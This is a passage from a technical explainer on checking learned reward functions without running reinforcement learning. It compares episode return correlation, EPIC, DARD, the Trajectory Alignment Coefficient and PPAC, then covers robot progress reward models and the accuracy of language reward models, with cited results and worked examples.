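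The expert trajectory for this correction should not be the one that trained the estimator. An estimator trained on only one demonstration can memorise it and give it an unusually high score, and the amount of memorisation may change from one update to the next. One of the other expert trajectories used to train the clone can be used instead. Scoring neighbouring rollouts with a single estimator also removes the drift.

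Without such a correction, raw scores can measure progress poorly. In *Imitation Learning by State-Only Distribution Matching*, Boborzi, Straehle and colleagues (2022) trained agents with several imitation methods and chose the best saved agent without using the true reward. For OPOLO, an adversarial method, they chose by either the lowest training loss or the highest learned reward over ten consecutive rounds of training. The true returns of the chosen agents varied widely. The team suggest that both measures are less informative because the agent and discriminator are trained against each other, so a higher score may mean that the agent has improved or that the discriminator has got worse. Their own method, which fits a model of the expert once and keeps it fixed, gave much more consistent results, although they ran each method only three times.

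## Do other checks that skip reinforcement learning predict its results better?

Some do predict its results better, although most of the evidence comes from a few rewards in simple tasks. Like the BC graph, these checks compare a learned reward with some standard on recorded behaviour. They differ in what they compare, and two of them don't need the true reward.

| Check | What it compares | What it needs | Problem it addresses |
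|---|---|---|---|
| Episode return correlation | Returns of whole trajectories | True reward, recorded trajectories | Judging a plot by eye |
| EPIC distance | Rewards for single transitions | True reward, recorded transitions | Potential shaping |
| DARD | Rewards for single transitions | The same, plus a model of the environment | EPIC's use of impossible transitions |
| Trajectory Alignment Coefficient | Rankings of trajectories | A person's ranking | No true reward |
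| Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient | Rankings of policies | Pairs of good and bad trajectories, and the environment | No true reward and no graded examples |

### Episode return correlation

The closest formal relative of the BC graph is episode return correlation (ERC), which Gleave and colleagues define as a baseline for their own measure. It takes one fixed reward and a set of trajectories, computes the Pearson correlation $\rho$ between learned and true returns, and converts it into a distance:

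$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

A correlation of 1 gives a distance of 0, no correlation gives 0.71, and a correlation of −1 gives 1. The distance grows quickly as the correlation drops below 1, so a correlation of 0.98 already gives a distance of 0.1.

Applied to the rollouts of a behaviour-cloning run, ERC would summarise how one reward estimator scores all the rollouts, which is one row of the grid of estimators and rollouts. The BC graph shows the diagonal, where each estimator scores only its matching rollouts. ERC therefore suits a finished reward that someone wants to reuse, and the BC graph suits a reward that keeps changing during training.

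Potential shaping can distort ERC in either direction when trajectories start in different states. Suppose two unrelated rewards are both shaped with a potential of 1,000 in start state X and 0 in start state Y. Every trajectory from X then loses 1,000 under both rewards, which outweighs all other differences in return, so the correlation is close to 1. If one reward has the 1,000 potential in X and the other has it in Y, the correlation is close to −1. In both cases, shaping leaves each reward's optimal policies unchanged.

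### How EPIC removes shaping

The Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) distance removes the shaping from two rewards before comparing them. It uses single transitions, each with a state $s$, an action $a$ and a next state $s'$, so it doesn't need complete episodes. The calculation has three steps.

1. For each state $s$, average the reward for leaving it over randomly drawn actions and next states. Call this average $m(s)$, and call its average over all states $\bar m$.
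2. Replace the reward for each transition with
$$C(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\, m(s') - m(s) - \gamma\,\bar m.$$
3. Do this for both rewards and compute the Pearson distance between the results over the coverage distribution, the set of transitions chosen for the check.

The second step works because a potential $\Phi(s)$ lowers every reward for leaving $s$ by the same amount. It lowers the average $m(s)$ by that amount too, so subtracting the average cancels the potential.

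For example, suppose a task has two places, Away and Goal, a discount factor of 0.9 and a reward of 1 for each step that ends at Goal. Shaping adds a potential of 10 at Goal. The average in step 1 for the shaped reward is then 5 at Away and −5 at Goal.

| Transition | Original reward | Shaped reward | Either reward after step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Away to Away | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Away to Goal | 1 | 10 | 0.5 |
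| Goal to Away | 0 | −10 | −0.5 |
| Goal to Goal | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The correlation between the original and shaped rewards is only 0.71, which gives a distance of 0.38. After step 2 the two rewards are identical, so the distance is zero.

EPIC also obeys the triangle inequality, which helps when the true reward is hard to query. If a stand-in is within 0.05 of the true reward and a learned reward is within 0.10 of the stand-in, the learned reward is within 0.15 of the true one.

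### What a small EPIC distance guarantees

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits the regret of the best policy for the learned reward. For finite numbers of states and actions,

$$\text{regret} \;\le\; \frac{16\,K\,\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\; D_{\text{EPIC}},$$

where $\lVert R\rVert_2$ measures the typical size of the true reward. The constant $K$ describes coverage. Neither the best policy for the true reward nor the best policy for the learned one may make any transition, at any time step, more than $K$ times as often as it occurs in the coverage distribution. The constant $C$ played the same part in the bound on regret in an earlier section.

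The bound is very loose in practice. If the true reward is always 1 or −1 and the discount factor is 0.99, returns lie between −100 and 100, so regret can never exceed 200. In the best case, $K = 1$, the bound is below 200 only if the distance is below 0.125, which requires a correlation above 0.97. With uniform coverage on a grid with 25 cells and four actions, $K$ can be as high as 25² × 4 = 2,500. The distance would then have to be below 0.00005.

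The theorem is still useful for choosing data. It gives a reason to cover every plausible transition, because a missing one makes $K$ infinite, and to avoid adding impossible ones, because they dilute the rest. It also applies to environments that behave differently from the training environment, provided that $K$ still holds there.

But a large distance doesn't guarantee failure. If the environment moves the agent to a random state whatever action it takes, all policies earn the same, so no reward can cause regret.

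### Tests in a maze

Gleave and colleagues tested both measures on the maze task from earlier sections, in which a point has to get around a wall to reach a goal. They learned one reward by regression on the true rewards, one from preferences between trajectories, and two with AIRL. They also wrote a deliberately faulty reward called Mirage, which is higher near a false goal than at the real one and is correct everywhere else.

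The table gives each reward's distance from the true reward on runs of a random policy, an expert, and a mixture of the two. The last two columns give new agents' true return, averaged over nine seeds, in the same maze and in one with the wall moved.

| Reward | EPIC: random / expert / mixture | ERC: random / expert / mixture | Same maze | Wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 / 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 / 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
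| Regression | 0.04 / 0.03 / 0.03 | 0.01 / 0.09 / 0.00 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Preferences | 0.07 / 0.10 / 0.06 | 0.02 / 0.36 / 0.02 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.57 / 0.52 / 0.40 | 0.55 / 0.52 / 0.24 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.78 / 0.93 / 0.89 | 0.80 / 0.72 / 0.96 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.02 / 0.00 / 0.40 | 0.04 / 0.00 / 0.17 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

EPIC and ERC both rank the four learned rewards in the same order on all three kinds of data, and separate the two that trained good agents from the two that didn't. EPIC's advantage is that its values depend less on the data. On expert runs, the preference reward's EPIC distance is 0.10, but its ERC distance is 0.36, not far from the 0.52 of a reward that failed. The team also tested deliberately unusual data distributions, such as runs confined to a tiny region without the goal. EPIC's ranking of the rewards changed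 for one of these distributions, and ERC's changed for all of them.

Converting the ERC distances back into correlations gives about 0.88 between the state-only AIRL reward's returns and the true returns on the mixture, and about 0.94 for Mirage. Both would look good on a plot, but new agents trained on either reward did very badly. The preference reward, which trained good agents, has a correlation above 0.999, so in this task few people reading a BC graph could tell by eye which rewards would train good agents.

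Mirage also shows that EPIC depends on coverage as much as any other check. A random policy rarely gets as far as the false goal, and an expert has no reason to go there, so Mirage looks nearly perfect on data from either one. The mixture reveals the flaw because expert actions take the agent around the wall and random actions then take it off the direct route. Clones of an expert would probably miss the false goal too, unless someone added noise to their actions.

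The maze results are good evidence that EPIC can separate sound rewards from useless ones, but not that it can rank rewards of similar quality. When the wall was moved, agents trained on the preference reward did slightly better than those trained on the regression reward, even though the preference reward had the larger EPIC distance.

### Transitions that cannot happen

EPIC first combines each state with randomly drawn next states, most of which the agent could never reach in one step. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) object in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* that a learned reward has no training data for such transitions. For example, a home robot's reward has never been fitted to a robot that teleports across the room, but its output for that transition still affects the distance.

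Their alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), uses a model of the environment to draw next states that the agent could actually reach:

$$C(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S'') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S',A,S'')\big].$$

Here $A$ is a random action, $S'$ is a state that can follow $s$, and $S''$ is a state that can follow $s'$. Potentials cancel as they do in EPIC. Only the last term can involve an impossible transition, because $S'$ and $S''$ come from different starting points, but the two states are usually close together.

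Wulfe's team compared the measures in a navigation task with bouncing balls and on a simulated robot arm. They trained agents on each reward and averaged the results over five runs. The distances in the table come from random actions.

| Task | Reward | DARD | EPIC | Agent's true return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing balls | True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | 9.6 |
| Bouncing balls | Regression | 0.03 | 0.69 | 12.0 |
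| Bouncing balls | Preferences | 0.11 | 0.70 | 10.8 |
| Robot arm | True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | 82.4 |
| Robot arm | Regression | 0.050 | 0.182 | 82.3 |
| Robot arm | Preferences | 0.064 | 0.165 | 32.8 |

In the bouncing-balls task, EPIC wrongly flags both learned rewards as poor. Their distances from the true reward are close to those of an unrelated reward, yet both trained better agents than the true reward did. The regression reward was learned from a shaped version of the true reward, which may have made training easier. On the robot arm, EPIC ranks the worse reward above the better one.

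To test their explanation, the team fitted another regression reward to randomly combined transitions like the ones EPIC uses. Its EPIC distance was only 0.014 in the first task and 0.027 in the second, so the impossible transitions had caused most of the error.

DARD ranks the two ordinary learned rewards correctly in both tasks, on random as well as expert data. But this is only one comparison per task, and the size of the distance poorly predicts how much return the agent loses. On the robot arm, the distance rises only from 0.050 to 0.064 while the agent's return falls by 60%.

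DARD also needs a good model of the environment, although a learned one gave nearly the same results in most cases. Wulfe and colleagues warn against using DARD where neighbouring transitions have almost the same reward, as on robots with short time steps and smooth rewards. The adjustment then leaves mostly noise. HalfCheetah may be such a case, since its speed can't change much in 0.05 seconds.

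A BC graph avoids impossible transitions because the estimators score only steps that a clone actually took. The drawback is that shaping stays in the returns.

### A person's ranking in place of the true reward

ERC, EPIC and DARD all need the true reward or a good stand-in. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, use a person's ranking of trajectories instead. Their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient goes through the pairs that the person has compared and checks whether the discounted learned returns give the same preference:

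$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}.$$

$P$ is the number of pairs on which the reward and the person agree, and $Q$ is the number on which they disagree. $X_0$ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and $Y_0$ is the number tied only for the person. The statistic is Kendall's tau-b, a version of Kendall's rank correlation that allows for ties.

The paper illustrates this with a self-driving car. The reward is 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A driver who crashes one time in ten has an expected return of 4 and so ranks above the parked car, but most people would prefer the parked car. The reward's ranking matches human preference on the other five of the six pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. The one disagreement is serious because an agent choosing between these two options would take the dangerous one.

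Potential shaping doesn't affect the coefficient in discounted, infinite-horizon tasks if both members of each pair have the same distribution of starting states. The team recommend using different kinds of trajectories, such as runs of partly trained agents, and also mention behaviour cloning (BC) as a source. So someone without a true reward could save the rollouts for a BC graph as usual, rank some of them by hand, and use that ranking for the horizontal axis.

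A small number of trajectories may be enough. For 54 reward functions in a grid task, coefficients from sets of 12 trajectories had an average rank correlation of 0.83 with coefficients from 1,200 trajectories. For sets of 25, the average was 0.93.

### Does the coefficient help people choose rewards?

The same team tested the coefficient with 11 reinforcement-learning practitioners. The task was a 4 × 4 grid in which an agent has to avoid hunger but can't eat while it is thirsty. Participants chose between two reward functions at a time. When they saw only the reward functions, they chose the one that trained better agents 65% of the time. This rose to 93% with the coefficient, and to 95% with the coefficient and a chart of the rankings. The team had determined which reward was better by training agents with three algorithms and many settings, so these figures do concern the results of reinforcement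 learning.

The choices were fairly easy, though. In 11 of the 12 pairs, agents trained on the worse reward went without hunger for fewer than two steps out of 200 on average, while agents trained on the better one managed about 30 or more. The 12 trajectories were also ranked by the task's own measure of success rather than by a person, so the study did not test the coefficient on rankings that contain human errors and inconsistencies.

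Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) set a harder task in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*. Eleven practitioners tuned eight weights in the reward for Lunar Lander, in which a simulated spacecraft has to land between two flags. One of the authors had compared 148 pairs of video clips, and the practitioners saw 15 of these pairs. All 11 could see the return their current weights gave each clip, and six also saw the coefficient.

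Agents trained on the final rewards of those six landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five. The standard errors are 18 and 20 percentage points, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Any benefit is somewhat surprising, because the coefficient only summarises returns that both groups could see. A single number may be easier to improve than 15 separate comparisons.

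The team then trained reward models to maximise a smooth version of the coefficient, Soft-TAC. For a pair in which the person prefers the first trajectory, it replaces "agree" or "disagree" with

$$\tanh\big(\alpha\,(G_1 - G_2)\big),$$

where $G_1$ and $G_2$ are the learned returns and $\alpha$ sets the sensitivity. A pair can never count for less than −1, however wrong the reward is about it. The usual loss for learning from preferences has no such limit. If the difference in returns is 10 in the wrong direction, that loss is about 10, so a few mislabelled pairs can dominate the training.

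In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, Soft-TAC produced faster drivers than the usual loss, with average laps of 270.7 seconds against 277.7. In Lunar Lander and on Hopper, the two losses did about equally well. Agents trained on Soft-TAC rewards on Hopper had an average return of 1,011, compared with 2,540 for agents trained on the true reward, so maximising agreement with people's rankings did not produce a reward that trained agents nearly as well as the true one. Once the coefficient has been used as the training objective, it is useful as a test only on new trajectories.

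### Ranking policies that improve step by step

Wang and colleagues propose the Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient (PPAC), a check that creates its own graded behaviour. It starts with pairs of trajectories, one preferred and one rejected, that begin in the same state, and then takes five steps.

1. Estimate the expert's Q-function from the preferred trajectories. For each state and action, $Q_E(s,a)$ is the total future reward from taking that action once and then following the expert.
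2. Train a behaviour clone on the rejected trajectories. This is the first and worst policy.
3. Improve the policy a little by making each action more likely in proportion to $e^{Q_E(s,a)/\alpha}$, where a larger $\alpha$ gives smaller steps. Repeat until the policy stops changing.
4. Keep $K$ policies, spaced about evenly by their estimated value.
5. From each starting state in the data, run every policy several times, rank the policies by their average learned return, and compute Spearman's correlation between this ranking and the order in which step 3 produced them. PPAC is the average of these correlations.

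Suppose a clone of the rejected runs picks the better of two actions 20% of the time, the two Q-values are 1 and 0, and $\alpha$ is 1. Three rounds of step 3 raise this to 40%, 65% and 83%. This gives a series of policies from bad to good, like the saved clones behind a BC graph, but ordering them doesn't require true returns.

The method assumes that all preferred trajectories come from one policy and that this policy is optimal for the true reward. It also needs enough data to estimate the Q-function well. The paper states that, under these conditions, every round of step 3 improves the policy's true value in every state.

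A small example shows that this doesn't always hold, even with an exact Q-function. In state A, a safe action ends the task with a reward of 5, and a risky action leads to state B, where the right action earns 10 and the wrong one earns 0. The expert takes the risky action and then the right one. The clone takes the risky action 20% of the time but takes the right action in B only 1% of the time, so its expected return is 4.0. With $\alpha = 5$, the next three policies have expected returns of 3.3, 4.1 and 7.5. The first round lowers the return because the policy goes to B more often before it has learned to take the right action there. On these four policies, the true reward would have a PPAC of only 0.8.

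### How well PPAC separates good rewards from bad ones

Wang and colleagues tested PPAC on HalfCheetah and on DoorKey, a grid task in which the agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. They wrote five rewards for each task: the true reward, a shaped version of it, one version with a small bonus for an irrelevant second goal, one with a large bonus for that goal, and an uninformative reward. The table shows the HalfCheetah results for PPAC and two variants. One variant makes its series of policies by adding noise to a behaviour clone, as D-REX does, and the other uses policies saved during adversarial imitation.

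| Reward | PPAC | Noisy clones | Adversarial imitation | Trajectory Alignment Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 1 |
| Shaped | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 1 |
| Small second goal | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 1 |
| Large second goal | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Random | −0.93 | −0.95 | −0.95 | −1 |

PPAC puts the rewards in the intended order, with clear gaps, on both HalfCheetah and DoorKey. The noisy clones also give the right order on HalfCheetah, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to make a BC graph from them. But on DoorKey they rate the shaped reward and the small second goal above the true reward.

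The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient cannot distinguish between the first four rewards, but this test put it at a disadvantage. The test compared only good runs with mediocre ones, and all four rewards score the good runs higher. A ranking of a dozen graded runs might have distinguished between them.

The random reward scored −0.93, although random numbers should give a correlation near zero. This particular reward probably happened to be lower for good running. On DoorKey, the uninformative reward was constant and scored −0.94, probably because better policies finish sooner and collect the reward fewer times.

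The paper also tests STARC, a later generalisation of EPIC that uses the true reward. In theory, shaping shouldn't affect STARC, but on HalfCheetah the shaped reward scored worse than the reward with a small second goal. Apparently, estimates from limited data don't always have the properties that hold in theory.

Wang and colleagues trained agents on the true reward to produce the trajectories, but they report none trained on the other four rewards. PPAC's scores match the order in which the team designed the rewards, but nobody knows whether an agent trained on a reward scoring 0.75 would do better than one trained on a reward scoring 0.52. The team calls PPAC "more of a necessity indicator", since a high score applies only to the behaviour that the trajectories cover. Freund's team interprets the BC graph the same way.

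### Ranking failed and successful robot runs

Developers of robot reward models have gone further in checking the models' scores against trained robots. In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model on over a million robot and human videos to estimate progress on a task. On a new test set of 976 trajectories, they checked whether the final estimates correctly ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task. Robometer's Kendall correlation was 0.64, compared with 0.50 for the best version of RoboReward, a rival model.

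This check catches faults missed by value-order correlation, which compares progress estimates with elapsed time. A version of Robometer trained only to predict progress had a value-order correlation of 0.93 but a ranking score of 0.31. Training it on comparisons between trajectories as well, including failed ones, raised the ranking score to 0.64 and barely changed the value-order correlation, which was 0.94.

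The team then tested whether better rankings led to better learning. They trained three versions of the model on a smaller set of simulated tasks, where the ranking scores were 0.63, 0.74 and 0.92. They then used each version as the reward on two new tasks. Agents learned fastest with the version that scored 0.92. That version also had the highest value-order correlation, so the experiment can't show which of the two measures mattered.

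On real robots, Liang and colleagues used the models to improve an existing policy that succeeded 20% of the time. On a simple task, Robometer raised the success rate to 85% and RoboReward raised it to 55%. On a two-stage task, the figures were 70% and 20%. Robometer, which ranks attempts better, gave the better result on both tasks, but the models were also used to detect success and end the attempt. RoboReward often gave its highest score when the robot picked up the wrong object, which stopped the attempt early and reinforced the mistake. Some of the difference may therefore come from detecting success rather than ranking attempts.

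*Grana* (Cao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a higher score on the same ranking benchmark, with an average of 0.688 over six groups of videos, compared with 0.655 for Robometer. Its model first identifies the unfinished part of a task and then estimates progress within it. If the robot has completed six of nine parts and drops a screw during the seventh, the estimate falls to 6/9, not to zero.

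The policy experiment with Grana is similar to a BC graph. Four reward models scored the same recorded rollouts of behaviour-cloned policies on two new tasks, and offline reinforcement learning then used these scores to train new policies. With Grana's scores, the robot succeeded in 65% of attempts to insert a star and 67% of attempts to move a tube. The best of the other reward sources reached 50% and 42%. Across the four models, a smaller error in predicted progress on 50 other tasks always went with a higher or equal success rate.

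This is some of the most direct evidence that a check without reinforcement learning can predict its results, but it is limited. The team ran only 20 attempts per policy on the first task and 12 on the second, so Grana's lead over the next best reward source is just three successes on each. The predictor was also the error in progress, not the ranking score. Offline training is a lenient test of a reward, because agents that stay close to good recordings can succeed even when the reward is wrong.

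In their survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) caution that a reward may improve a policy without measuring progress accurately, and that an accurate estimate of progress may still be unsuitable for controlling a robot in real time.

### Accuracy of language reward models

For language models, the standard check is accuracy, meaning how often the reward model and a human annotator prefer the same response out of two. In a synthetic setting, Wen, Lou and colleagues (*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, 2025) found a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy trained with it. Reward models with similar accuracy could produce policies of quite different quality, and the strength of the correlation depended on how accuracy was measured.

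Accuracy can mislead because it counts every pair equally, while training favours the answers that score highest. Suppose ten answers have true qualities from 1 to 10, which makes 45 pairs. One reward model puts the worst answer on top and ranks the rest correctly, so it gets nine pairs wrong. Another reverses the order of the four worst answers and, separately, of the next three, so it also gets nine pairs wrong. Both have an accuracy of 80%, but a policy that always gives the top-scoring answer has a quality of 1 with the first model and 10 with the second. With 1,000 answers, a model whose only mistake is putting the worst one on top has an accuracy of 99.8%.

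The newer study *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* found that general benchmarks predict reinforcement learning results less well than tests on the training prompts do. A reward model's rank on a public leaderboard is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform in a particular training run.
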